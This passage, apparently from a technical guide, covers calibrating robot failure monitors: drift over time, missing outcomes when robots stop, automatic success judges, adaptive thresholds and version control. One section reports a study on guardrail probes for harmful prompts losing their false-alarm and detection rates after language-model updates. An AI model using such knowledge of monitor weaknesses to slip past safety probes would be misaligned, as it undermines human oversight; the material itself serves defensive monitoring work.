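| Selective risk by named group | Failures concentrated under a known condition | Conditions that nobody listed, and moderate differences in small groups | Outcomes of accepted attempts, and each attempt's group |
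| Search for hidden regions | Overconfidence or underconfidence under unlisted conditions | Rare conditions, and weak effects in small data sets | Thousands of outcomes, with the input features |

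## How calibration decays over time

A false-alarm rate measured in March may not hold in June, even if the robot is working at the same table with the same cups. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that the same command can have a different effect once gripper pads wear, a camera mount shifts or a motor heats up. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) adds that motor output falls as a battery discharges.

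### Four patterns of change

| Pattern | Example for the cup arm | Error rates over time | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden change | Someone knocks the camera | A step | Put the camera back, or recalibrate using only rollouts after the step |
| Gradual wear | The gripper pads lose their grip | A slope | Replace the pads |
| Recurring condition | Low sun shines on the table every evening | High in the evenings, with little change in the weekly average | Treat evenings as a separate regime |
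| Change in task mix | More orders contain glasses | The overall rate moves, but the rate for each kind of cup does not | Use a threshold for each kind of cup |

Recalibration can hide wear and so make it worse. Fitting a threshold to rollouts with worn pads makes their weaker grip count as normal, whereas replacing the pads should restore the old scores.

### Testing in time order

Shuffling old rollouts before splitting them into calibration and test sets hides gradual change. In the bell-curve example, suppose wear raises the scores of successful rollouts by 0.1 each week. After ten weeks, engineers shuffle all the rollouts, set the threshold on one half and test it on the other. They find a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, because both halves contain the same mixture of weeks. In the eleventh week the rate is 12 per cent. If they had set the threshold on the first eight weeks and tested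 it on the last two, they would have found a rate of 12 per cent before the eleventh week began.

*How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (Liu, 2026) measured this effect on 40 million online advertisements, using models that predict whether a person will click. For the simplest model, the expected calibration error on a random split was only 55 to 62 per cent of the error on the first day after training. But the error didn't grow steadily with time. It averaged 0.0091 on the first day, 0.0116 on the second and 0.0057 on the fourth. It is therefore better to measure a calibrator's error than to rely on a fixed expiry date.

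Engineers should plot the false-alarm and missed-failure rates for each regime by period, with uncertainty intervals, and mark the dates of repairs, camera moves and software updates. Plotting the same rates by hour of day can reveal recurring conditions. For these plots, *Physical AI* recommends recording the observation, the intended action, the measured response, the hardware and software configuration, any intervention and the verified outcome.

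### When the robot stops, the outcome is missing

Normal operation doesn't supply all the outcomes these plots need, because nobody sees how a stopped attempt would have ended. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of banks, which never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid a loan.

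If the monitor had stopped the cup arm each time it raised an alarm during the 200 attempts, engineers would have seen 152 successes, 10 failures and 38 stops. If all 38 stopped attempts would have failed had they continued, the false-alarm rate is 0 and the missed-failure rate is 21 per cent. If all 38 would have succeeded, the false-alarm rate is 20 per cent and the missed-failure rate is 100 per cent. Engineers couldn't tell from these records where the true rates fall between these extremes.

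Refitting the threshold on completed attempts raises the false-alarm rate, because every success among them scored below the old threshold. If engineers set the new threshold to stop 5 per cent of those successes, the true false-alarm rate rises from 5 to 9.75 per cent. After five such refits, each on new rollouts, it is 26 per cent.

Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging*, found a similar problem in decision systems where only the chosen action's outcome is observed. They used a standard method with a target of 90 per cent of outcomes falling inside its prediction sets, and its long-run guarantee applied to the observed outcomes. When the probability of choosing an action could be as low as 0.1 per cent, the sets for the worst-affected action contained only about 42 per cent of the outcomes that action would have produced.

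### Letting a random sample continue

The most direct remedy is to let some attempts continue after an alarm, under supervision and only where this is safe. At each alarm, the software allows the arm to continue with probability p, so each continued attempt represents 1/p alarms.

Suppose the monitor raises 380 alarms in 2,000 attempts and p is 0.2. The arm continues after 76 of those alarms, succeeding 16 times and failing 60 times. Among the attempts without an alarm, 1,520 succeed and 100 fail. With a weight of 5, the continued attempts represent 80 successes and 300 failures, so the false-alarm rate is 80/(80 + 1,520), or 5%.

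| | False-alarm rate | Missed-failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each continued attempt counts once | 1% | 63% |
| Each continued attempt counts five times | 5% | 25% |

The weights remove the bias but add noise. The standard error of the false-alarm rate is about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.5 if every attempt had continued.

The probability of continuing can differ between kinds of cup, as long as it is never zero and the software records it. If the arm never continues with a glass, weighting cannot recover the false-alarm rate for glasses. Qiao and colleagues likewise assume a minimum probability for every action, and suggest 1 per cent as a practical reference for the setting they tested. The choice must also be random, because if a supervisor lets only the safe-looking attempts continue, the weighted false-alarm rate will be too high.

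When it is unsafe to let the robot continue, engineers can disable the stops and run periodic trials with unbreakable cups, though the results may not apply to glasses. Alternatively, a person can watch the recording up to the stop and judge what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such expert guesses for cardiac-arrest patients whose potential for recovery nobody could observe, and evaluates these patients separately from those with known outcomes. Robot engineers should likewise keep guessed and observed outcomes separate.

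### Automatic judges of success

Even when an attempt runs to the end, someone has to record whether it succeeded. Developers increasingly give this job to a vision-language model that watches the video. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources with different robots, cameras and tasks. The best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 77 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It is a 2025 model, so newer ones may do better. The table shows five of the sources.

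| Source | Task | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC | Tabletop tasks with deliberate mistakes | 90% | 95% | 72% |
| PhAIL | Moving items between bins | 89% | 67% | 61% |
| ArmNetBench | Stacking, inserting and folding with low-cost arms | 71% | 78% | 60% |
| RH20T | Varied tasks with a person steering the robot | 60% | 71% | 57% |
| REASSEMBLE | Assembling parts on a board | 60% | 58% | 52% |

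The judges did best when the outcome was clear from which object had moved. They did little better than guessing when the outcome depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully inserted. In the cases Navasardyan and colleagues inspected, Gemma tended to classify ambiguous attempts as successes. In one case, grapes appeared to be in the gripper in one camera view, but the other two views showed them on the table. Gemma received all three views and still classified the attempt as a success.

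All five judges trained specifically on robot failures had lower average scores than the general models they were built from, although two of the gaps were under half a percentage point. In a separate run, cropping the video to the area that decides the outcome raised Gemini's average slightly, from 77.3 to 79.7 per cent. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

Judges with this accuracy can badly distort estimates of a monitor's error rates. Suppose a judge is right about 77 per cent of successes and 77 per cent of failures, and all 2,000 attempts in the earlier example run to the end. The judge's labels would give a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent instead of the true 5 per cent, and a missed-failure rate of 63 per cent instead of 25 per cent. Engineers can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates at that site, which requires people to label a random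 sample of attempts with and without alarms.

### What 200 rollouts can show

Suppose engineers have 200 successful rollouts with known outcomes, including those in which an alarm sounded, and the target false-alarm rate is 5 per cent. The standard error is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = 0.015,

or about 1.5 percentage points. An observed rate of 10 per cent means 20 false alarms when engineers expected 10. If the true rate were still 5 per cent, 20 or more would occur only 0.3 per cent of the time. An observed rate of 6 per cent means 12 false alarms, and at least that many would occur 30 per cent of the time.

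If engineers investigate whenever they count 16 or more, they have an 86 per cent chance of detecting a true rise to 10 per cent, but only a 15 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 6 per cent. They would need about 3,100 successful rollouts for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the smaller rise. The threshold's true rate may also have differed from 5 per cent from the start, so engineers need to measure a baseline soon after deployment.

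### Repeated checks

If nothing has changed, the rule of 16 gives a false signal in 4.4 per cent of checks. Engineers who apply it to 200 new rollouts every week have a 91 per cent chance of at least one false signal in a year.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart is designed for continuous checking. To detect a rise from 5 to 10 per cent in the share of successful rollouts that raise an alarm, it adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693 for each successful rollout with an alarm and subtracts 0.054 for each one without. The sum resets to zero whenever it falls below zero. With a limit of 4, the chart signals after about 160 successful rollouts on average if the rate is 10 per cent, and after about 3,900 if it is still 5. If the rate is 6 per cent, each rollout still lowers the sum on average, so this chart isn't suited to detecting such a small change.

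A CUSUM chart will give a false signal if it runs long enough. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) describes a stricter test based on betting. A gambler starts with 1 unit and makes bets that are fair if nothing has changed. If nothing has, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. For the cup arm, the gambler could double their wealth at each false alarm and multiply it by 0.947 at each successful rollout without one. This bet is fair at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, because 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 1.

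The gambler loses heavily during a long period without change. After 1,000 successful rollouts at 5 per cent, their wealth is typically below a millionth of a unit. If the rate then rises to 10 per cent, they need about 950 more rollouts to reach 20 units. Liu and colleagues solve this by dividing the initial wealth among many possible starting times and holding each share in cash until its starting time. After 4,000 to 8,000 unchanged observations, their method detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier methods.

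### Drift alarms without outcomes

A conformal martingale applies the same betting idea to scores, so it needs no outcomes. It compares each new score with a reference set, and p is the share of reference scores at or below the new one. If nothing has changed, p averages about ½, and multiplying the wealth by 1 + b(p − ½) is a nearly fair bet for any b between −2 and 2. Because a finite reference set is never perfectly typical, the bet is not exactly fair, so Liu and colleagues reduce the wealth slightly at each bet to keep the guarantee. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) also reuses one frozen reference set, but checks its false-signal rate by experiment because it has no proof for that case.

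Such an alarm is evidence that the scores have changed, but the arm may still work as well as before. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) shows that conformal martingales generally can't distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. The versions it tested also missed shifts that were present from the start, because they had no earlier data for comparison. When the shift came early in deployment, only a small fraction of runs detected it, even though it cut accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. The heavier but identical-looking cup from the earlier concept-shift example may not cause a drift alarm.

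*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) treats the response to an alarm as a separate decision. For a robot, a sensible first response is to run trials with known outcomes. Even without an alarm, engineers need to check outcomes regularly.

### A threshold that adjusts itself

Adaptive conformal methods change the threshold after every outcome. In the form analysed by Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, the update for successful rollouts is

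q_{t+1} = q_t + η(e_t − δ),

where q_t is the threshold, η is the step size, δ is the tolerated false-alarm rate, and e_t is 1 if successful rollout t triggered an alarm and 0 otherwise. With δ = 0.05, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.95η and each success without an alarm lowers it by 0.05η.

Suppose all scores lie between 0 and B. The threshold falls whenever it is above B, because no score can trigger an alarm, and rises whenever it is below 0, because every score triggers one. It can therefore never leave the range by more than η. The threshold's total movement is η times the difference between the actual and expected numbers of false alarms, so that difference is at most (B + η)/η. With B = 1 and η = 0.05, the limit is 21. After 1,000 successful rollouts, the average false-alarm rate must be between 2.9 and 7.1 per cent, regardless of any changes to the camera or the cups. *Adaptive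 Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), which introduced the approach, proves this kind of guarantee without any assumption about the data.

The guarantee covers only the average false-alarm rate, so the rate can be much higher in a particular hour or regime. If the arm has no false alarms in 800 successful daytime rollouts and 50 in 200 evening ones, the average is 5 per cent, but the evening rate is 25 per cent. A later method in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) keeps the rate close to the target over any local stretch of time, but two regimes that alternate within that stretch can still have very different rates. Neither guarantee limits missed failures.

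Adaptation also has a drawback when nothing changes. Over 10,000 successes, even a perfect fixed threshold would typically give about 22 more or fewer false alarms than the expected 500. The adaptive rule has to keep the difference within 21 however long it runs, so it moves the threshold away from the right value to offset chance variation. Gui and colleagues prove that some such drawback is unavoidable if the average rate has to approach its target faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of outcomes.

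#### Updates with missing outcomes

Engineers can apply the rule only if they know which alarms were false. If the arm stops at every alarm, the only successes they see are those without an alarm, and each of these lowers the threshold until the arm stops on every attempt. To correct for this, they can let the arm continue after a random sample of alarms and divide each update by the probability of seeing that outcome. Suppose 100 successful rollouts include five false alarms, and the arm continues after each alarm with probability p = 0.2. Engineers then see one false alarm on average, which raises the threshold by 0.95η / 0.2 = 4.75η and balances the 95 downward steps of 0.05η.

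In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) used this kind of weighting on a robot arm that wiped a line with a sponge while a person occasionally corrected it. When the person switched from a straight path to a zigzag, the robot's uncertainty rose and it asked for help more often than it did with an earlier method. Zhao and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds in the long run, but caution that real robot deployments are finite.

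### When a new threshold is not enough

In the bell-curve example, when only the successes' scores rose, raising the threshold to bring false alarms back to 5 per cent meant missing 63 per cent of failures. An adaptive threshold would settle at about that point, and engineers who watched only the false-alarm rate would think they had solved the problem, when they would still need a score that better separates successes from failures.

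*AdaptNC* (Tumu, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) makes a similar argument about prediction regions, the areas where a robot or another moving object should soon be. Adjusting the threshold changes a region's size but not its shape. If a worn motor makes a drone drift to one side, a region that stays symmetrical has to grow in every direction to include the new errors. Their method refits the shape as well as adjusting the threshold.

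Tumu and colleagues tested a method that adapts both the shape of its regions and the threshold on a drone with gradually degrading motors. They aimed for regions that contained the drone's true position 90 per cent of the time. The regions contained it 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 87.4 per cent for a method that adapted only the threshold, and had about a tenth of the volume of that method's regions. When the researchers changed the shape without recalculating the threshold on recent data, the figure fell to 80.1 per cent. These regions do not decide when a robot should stop, so the experiment supports the general argument but does not show how much a refitted failure score would help.

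### Is frequent recalibration always safer?

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* recommends adaptive calibration or refitted thresholds for long deployments. However, the advertising study is evidence against refitting as often as possible.

Liu refitted two kinds of calibrator for three models on the latest six hours of data, then applied them to the following period, usually the next day. With four test days for each of two training periods, this gave 48 cases. Recalibration reduced the expected calibration error by up to 61 per cent, but increased it in 16 cases. When Liu retrained the models with two other random seeds, the error increased in 14 and 17 cases. In the worst case, the error more than doubled, from 0.0054 to 0.0112.

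In many of the harmful cases, the models had predicted too few clicks in the evening and then too many the next day, so the new calibrator raised the next day's predictions when they were already too high. Too little data was probably not the main cause, because the six-hour samples contained between 620,000 and 1 million advertisements.

On the test days for which Liu could compare different amounts of data, recalibrating on six hours of data caused harm in 13 to 17 of 36 cases, compared with 3 to 5 for 12 hours and 9 to 11 for 24 hours. A small sample spread over 12 hours gave 88 per cent of the benefit of using all the data from those hours, so the time span mattered more than the number of examples. The model's calibration error on the latest data didn't reliably predict when recalibration would help.

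The study covers ten days of advertising from 2014, and its two training periods overlap, so the best time span for a robot could be quite different. But a threshold fitted to Friday evening's rollouts may still be wrong for Monday morning, however many rollouts it uses.

Robots also produce far fewer outcomes, so each refit adds more chance error. Engineers who refit every week on 19 new successes have a 40 per cent chance, over ten weeks, of setting at least one threshold whose true false-alarm rate exceeds 14.6 per cent. If nothing has changed, adding the new rollouts to the old ones works better. After a sudden change, the old rollouts are misleading and engineers should refit without them. In either case, the calibration rollouts should span the hours and conditions in which the arm will work. Engineers should also compare the old and new thresholds on later rollouts before switching.

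## Why the policy, encoder, calibrator and threshold need one version

A software update can change a monitor's error rates even if the camera, cups and table stay the same. Suppose engineers retrain the cup arm's policy to handle glasses but keep the old threshold. The new policy may be better, but they haven't measured how many of its successes the old threshold would stop or how many of its failures the threshold would miss. They measured the old error rates on one stack version, a recorded combination of policy, encoder, calibrator, threshold and test settings. If they change any part, they don't know the new combination's error rates until they test it.

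### How each part depends on the others

The encoder determines what the score measures. The LLMD score in *VLA-FAIL*, for example, depends on the policy's features and its training data. Retraining usually changes both, so a score that was normal for one release can be alarming for the next.

The policy determines which states the robot visits. An arm that has learned to lift cups by the handle produces different images from one that grips the rim, so its scores can differ even if the encoder is unchanged. *ActProbe* (2026) computes its score from the policy's actions alone, on the grounds that internal features mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour and so transfer poorly between tasks. Even with this method, retraining the policy changes its actions and therefore the scores.

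The calibrator depends on a fixed relation between score and success. The cup arm's Platt curve, σ(−4u + 3), turns a score of u = 0.4 into a confidence of 0.80. Suppose a new encoder halves every score and changes nothing else. An attempt that used to score 0.4 now scores 0.2, and the old curve gives it a confidence of 0.90, although such attempts still succeed 80 per cent of the time. Refitting the curve doubles the coefficient α from 4 to 8 and brings the confidence back to 0.80.

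A new calibrator may require a new threshold, depending on how engineers chose the old one. A rule based on costs, such as calling a person when the chance of success is below 0.9, works with any accurate calibrator, but a threshold chosen for its false-alarm rate works only with the original calibration curve. On that curve, a confidence threshold of 0.5 stops the arm once the score reaches 0.75. If a refit lowers β from 3 to 2.2, the same threshold stops the arm at 0.55, so more successful attempts trigger alarms even though the configuration file still lists 0.5.

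A threshold that varies over the rollout, one option Podolinsky and colleagues list, also needs refitting if the new policy works faster or slower.

Engineers therefore have to finalize the policy before calibration. *EqC* (2026), a study of robots that keep learning new tasks, freezes the policy's saved weights before calibrating the failure detector and keeps them frozen throughout the analysis.

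### What each change invalidates

| Change | What it invalidates | What engineers can reuse | What they must refit or retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder used only by the monitor | Score, calibrator and threshold | Stored observations and outcomes | Refit the score, rescore the stored rollouts, then refit the calibrator and threshold |
| Encoder shared with the policy | The policy's behaviour and everything after it | Stored observations, for a first check only | Run new rollouts and refit the score, calibrator and threshold |
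| Policy weights | Success rate, states visited, score distribution | Stored observations, for a first check only | Run new rollouts, check the ranking, then refit the calibrator and threshold |
| Score formula or its reference data | Calibrator and threshold | Stored observations and outcomes | Rescore the stored rollouts and refit both |
| Calibrator | Any threshold chosen for its error rates | Raw scores and outcomes | Recompute the threshold and measure both error rates |
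| Threshold | The recorded error rates | Raw scores and outcomes | Measure both error rates on rollouts that played no part in choosing it |
| Action-chunk length, numerical precision or image processing | The policy's behaviour, and often the scores | Stored observations, for a first check only | Run new rollouts and measure both error rates |
| Camera, gripper, objects or site | The deployment regime | The software | Calibrate the new regime |

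Stored rollouts stop being a valid calibration set once engineers train on them. If they retrain the policy on the cup arm's successful rollouts, any score that measures distance from the training data will fall for those rollouts, and a threshold set on them will be too low for new successes. Engineers should keep the calibration rollouts out of every later training run, or collect new ones.

### A frozen threshold after language-model updates

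Language models provide the clearest measurements of how an update affects an old threshold, because researchers can run the same thousands of inputs before and after the update. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a probe (a linear classifier that reads a model's internal activations) to recognise harmful prompts. They set its threshold so that 1 per cent of harmless prompts would trigger a false alarm, then replaced the language model with an updated one and kept the probe and threshold.

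The tests covered 16 public updates, two of them also on a second set of prompts, making 18 cases. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cases, fell by at least half in one and changed less in the other seven. ROC-AUC, which measures ranking, changed by no more than 0.0058 in any case.

| Update | New false-alarm rate relative to the old | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | ROC-AUC, before and after |
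|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 times | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, base models | 3.2 times | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 times | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 times | 73%, 74% | 0.978, 0.977 |
| OLMo 2, second to third training stage | 1.05 times | 83%, 84% | 0.986, 0.986 |
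| Tulu 3, last training stage | 0.9 times | 83%, 81% | 0.987, 0.987 |

The first row shows the largest rise in false alarms, from an average of 1.01 per cent to 15.12 per cent. (The ratio is 17.4, rather than about 15, because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the prompts.) In all ten cases with many more false alarms, the probe also caught more harmful prompts, as if someone had lowered the threshold. After the update to Mistral 7B Instruct, false alarms instead almost disappeared, but the probe caught only half as many harmful prompts as before.

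The seven milder cases include four late training stages of OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, so an update does not always make a threshold unusable, but it is hard to tell in advance which updates will. Eight of the nine cases in the first part of the study had large rises, compared with two of nine in the second. The two parts used different kinds of update and different prompt formats, so Shire and Kim could not say which difference mattered.

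The amount of retraining didn't predict how far the false-alarm rate would move off target either. In a separate experiment, Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on data about safe answers. The false-alarm rate was typically off target by a factor of about 10 across the model's layers after 25 training steps, but by a factor of about 5 after 100 steps. With general instruction data, the factor was about 1.6 after 25 steps. Comparing the old and new activations directly didn't reveal the problem either. For the Llama update, a standard similarity measure, on which 1 means that the two sets have the same geometry, stayed at or above 0.993 in every layer, but the false-alarm rate tripled.

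An update can also cause problems in only some settings. After the Phi update, the probe flagged about as many ordinary harmless prompts as before, but 2.2 times as many from a set of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. Similarly, a robot team that retests a new release only with paper cups could miss a problem that appears with glasses.

### Estimating the new false-alarm rate without labels

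Most of these changes follow from two numbers, the mean and the spread of the scores of harmless prompts. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the values after it. Shire and Kim moved each old score s to

s′ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) σ₁/σ₀

and counted how many of the moved scores reached the old threshold. Before they had any scores for the second group of updates, they wrote down how accurate they expected this model to be. It predicted the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer. Among the 22 where the rate had moved by more than that factor, it succeeded in 17. Using the change in the mean alone, it succeeded in only 9.

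The spread of the scores matters because the threshold lies far into the tail. Suppose the scores of harmless cases follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 2.33, for a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. An update that raises the mean to 0.5 increases the rate to 3.4 per cent. An update that instead raises the standard deviation to 1.2 increases it to 2.6 per cent, and one that does both increases it to 6.4 per cent.

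Shire and Kim turned this into a check that engineers can run before deploying an update. They pass the stored harmless prompts through the new model, measure the new mean and standard deviation, and compute

G = Q((t − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((t − μ₀)/σ₀),

where t is the threshold and Q(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve value exceeds z. The check flags an update if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example above, G is 6.4.

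They compared it with other checks on 156 combinations of update and layer, and counted a combination as damaged if the measured false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC falls by at least 0.05, or to below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Mean and spread of stored harmless prompts | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored harmless prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
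| General statistical test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The ranking rule missed nearly all the damage because the ranking had hardly changed. The direct count worked about as well as the bell-curve formula and is simpler, but it needs many stored cases. Shire and Kim had 1,000 harmless prompts per combination. With 20 successful rollouts, a robot team can't measure a 5 per cent rate with any precision, and its estimate of the standard deviation has a standard error of about 16 per cent. With so few rollouts, the check could reveal a large shift but could not confirm that the old threshold still works.

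In all nine cases where Shire and Kim reset the threshold on the stored harmless prompts, the false-alarm rate returned, on average, to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, but detection didn't always recover. After the first Mistral update, the probe with the reset threshold caught 35 per cent of harmful prompts on one data set and 63 per cent on the other, down from 40 and 71 per cent before the update. In the other seven cases, detection stayed close to its old level or improved.

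### Replacing or compressing a model

Replacing a model can move the right threshold even further. Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, studied six small language models as gates that decide when an assistant should offer a hint during a conversation. The threshold that gave a 2 per cent false-alarm rate varied more than threefold across the six. In the worst case, running one gate at another's threshold lowered F1, the combined measure of precision and recall, by 28.0 points.

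Testing a few replacements might not have revealed this. The thresholds that maximised F1 were between 0.59 and 0.62 for four of the gates, but 0.24 and 0.13 for the two Gemma models. Testing only the first four could have made 0.60 look like a safe default. The gate that ranked cases best also had the highest ECE, so good ranking did not indicate good calibration.

Compressing a model can change its confidence while barely changing its decisions. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, removed the top seven of 28 layers from a model that chooses between named options. The shortened model made the same choice as the full model on about 99 per cent of 1,494 test questions, but its mean confidence fell from 92 to 35 per cent and its ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.52.

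These averages limit how many answers can reach a confidence threshold of 0.8. At least 61 per cent of the original model's answers must have reached it, or the mean could not have been 92 per cent, but at most 44 per cent of the shortened model's answers can. A system that passes low-confidence answers to a person would therefore pass on many more with the shortened model, although the answers had hardly changed.

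Refitting a calibrator reduced the ECE to 0.01, so the shortened model still separated likely from unlikely answers well. Khan and Tiwari also tried a simpler repair on a version with six layers removed. Fitting a single constant, without labels, reduced its ECE from 0.39 to 0.04. On questions with a set of options that the model had not seen in training, the repaired model's ECE was 0.07.

A version record that lists only "8-bit" would not distinguish between conversions that can have very different effects. When Khan and Tiwari rounded the weights to 8 bits with a separate scale for each output of a layer, 7 of the 1,494 decisions changed. When they used a common software library's "dynamic int8" mode, which also rounds the values passed between layers, 450 decisions changed and accuracy fell from 87 to 67.5 per cent.

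These three studies show that an update can move scores past an old threshold when the inputs stay the same. None of them tested a robot, and on a robot a new policy also changes the inputs.

### When stored rollouts can be rescored

If a monitor has its own encoder, engineers can replace that encoder without affecting the robot's movements. They pass the stored images, joint readings and instructions through the new encoder, compute new scores and set a new threshold. The rollouts stored as successes are still successes, and the conformal guarantee still applies, provided the regime is the same and nobody trained the new encoder on those rollouts. This works only if engineers saved the raw observations, since they can't compute new features from old scores.

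Most of the monitors described so far read the policy's own features, so a new encoder changes the robot's movements as well as the score. Rescoring stored rollouts only tests the new score on states that the old policy reached. Suppose the old policy gripped cups by the rim and the new one uses the handle. The stored rollouts contain no handle grasps, so they can't show whether a successful handle grasp triggers an alarm. Their outcomes are also out of date, because a cup that the old policy dropped might be easy for the new one.

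Rescoring is still a useful first check because it doesn't require moving the arm. If 8 of 20 stored successes now score above the old threshold, engineers can reject that threshold. If none do, they still need to run the new policy.

In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) show how exact a replay has to be. They recomputed policy features for recorded runs of real robot arms by passing each run's observations through the same saved weights that had controlled the arm. The policies choose actions partly from random noise, which nobody had recorded, so the team drew new noise. They accepted a task only if the median difference between the replayed and recorded actions was at most 2 degrees, which excluded two sets of weights.

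The same policy can end up in different states even when it starts from the same scene with the same random seed. Jadhav and colleagues reran two simulated attempts this way. In one, the actions matched the recorded actions throughout. In the other, they matched for the first four predictions and then differed by up to twice the size of a typical action. Retraining the policy can cause much larger differences.

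Reweighting the old rollouts, as in weighted conformal prediction, is unlikely to remove the need for new ones when the policy changes. To weight a rollout, we divide the new policy's probability for each action chunk by the old policy's, then multiply these ratios together. If a rollout has 40 chunks and each ratio is 1.1, its weight is about 45, so a few rollouts would dominate the calculation. Reweighting also can't show how often handle grasps succeed if the old policy never attempted any.

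### Recorded robots after a change of policy

Jadhav and colleagues also provide direct evidence from real robots, using 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on low-cost SO-101 arms. For each VLA, they fitted a failure monitor on ten runs of one task, then switched to another task without signalling the change to the monitor. Each task had its own fine-tuned policy, so nearly every switch changed both the task and the policy's weights.

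Before the switch, the monitor gave a failed run a higher score than a successful run of the same task 62 per cent of the time, averaged over the four VLAs. Afterwards the figure was 54 per cent, close to guessing. For π0 it stayed at 58 per cent. The monitors were weak to begin with, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the new task and the new weights. Still, the result differs from the language-model updates, where the ranking held and a new threshold could fix much of the problem. Engineers who change a policy should check the ranking before they use rollouts to set a new threshold.

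Jadhav and colleagues then used the outcome of each run to refit the monitor's last linear layer, keeping the rest of its network fixed and penalising large changes from the original layer. In the first ten runs after a switch, the updated monitor did no better than the frozen one. In runs 21 to 30, it ranked failures above successes 71 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the frozen monitor. Before the switch, however, the updated monitor did worse, at 56 per cent against 62.

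A monitor that learns after every run also changes how it computes its score, so engineers need to save its current parameters with each decision to be able to reproduce an alarm. The threshold has to adapt too. In simulation, Jadhav and colleagues adjusted it after each successful run and kept the overall false-alarm rate between 8 and 9 per cent, against a target of 10. When the light and the objects changed together, the rate rose to between 19 and 37 per cent. They report no false-alarm rate for the real robot arms, because five calibration runs were too few to set a threshold for the 10 per cent target.

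### Settings that belong in the version

The same weights can behave differently under different settings. Hwang and colleagues tested one saved π0.5 policy in simulation. With the command from its documentation, which makes the policy carry out 10 movements before taking a new observation, it succeeded in 391 of 400 runs. With the 50 movements specified in its configuration file, it succeeded 365 times.

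Failures rose from 9 to 35. If a monitor's threshold still gave a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and a 25 per cent missed-failure rate, the share of failures among attempts without an alarm would rise from 0.6 to 2.5 per cent.

The monitor's error rates would probably change as well. If it computes one score per chunk, a rollout of 200 movements has 20 scores with the shorter setting and 4 with the longer one. The highest of 4 scores is usually lower than the highest of 20, so a threshold chosen for the shorter setting would miss more failures. The score in *VLA-FAIL* that compares overlapping action chunks could stop working, because if π0.5 predicts 50 movements, successive chunks overlap by 40 when it carries out 10 of them but don't overlap when it carries out all 50.

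Chunk length also affects rules that require several consecutive predictions above a threshold. *EqC* raises an alarm only after its signal has stayed above the threshold for a set number of predictions, and it chooses that number and the threshold together. If the number is three and the robot makes 20 movements per second, the third prediction comes one second after the first with chunks of 10 movements. With chunks of 50, it comes five seconds after the first, and the robot may already have dropped the cup.

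No single chunk length is best for every policy. Shorter execution raised π0.5's success rate by 5 percentage points on average but lowered X-VLA's by 25. Hwang and colleagues tested 64 combinations of eight settings, including image compression, cropping and numerical precision. X-VLA's success rate ranged from 47 to 97.5 per cent across these combinations, while its standard deviation across random seeds was less than 1 percentage point.

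The test environment should be recorded for the same reason. OpenVLA succeeded in 68 per cent of attempts on one group of tasks when Hwang and colleagues reset the random seed before each attempt. The success rate was 78 per cent when they let the random sequence continue, as OpenVLA's developers had, and matching the developers' simulator version raised it to 88 per cent. An engineer comparing two releases could easily mistake such a difference for an improvement in the policy.

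Some changes have little effect. When Shire and Kim moved a language model to a different type of graphics processor, its activations changed slightly in 16 of 17 layers, but the false-alarm rate changed by at most 0.3 per cent of its value. Khan and Tiwari changed the number of questions processed at once, and none of the 2,294 decisions changed. Engineers should still record these settings, but a short check on stored inputs may be enough when only the hardware changes.

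### Keeping the meaning of a score fixed

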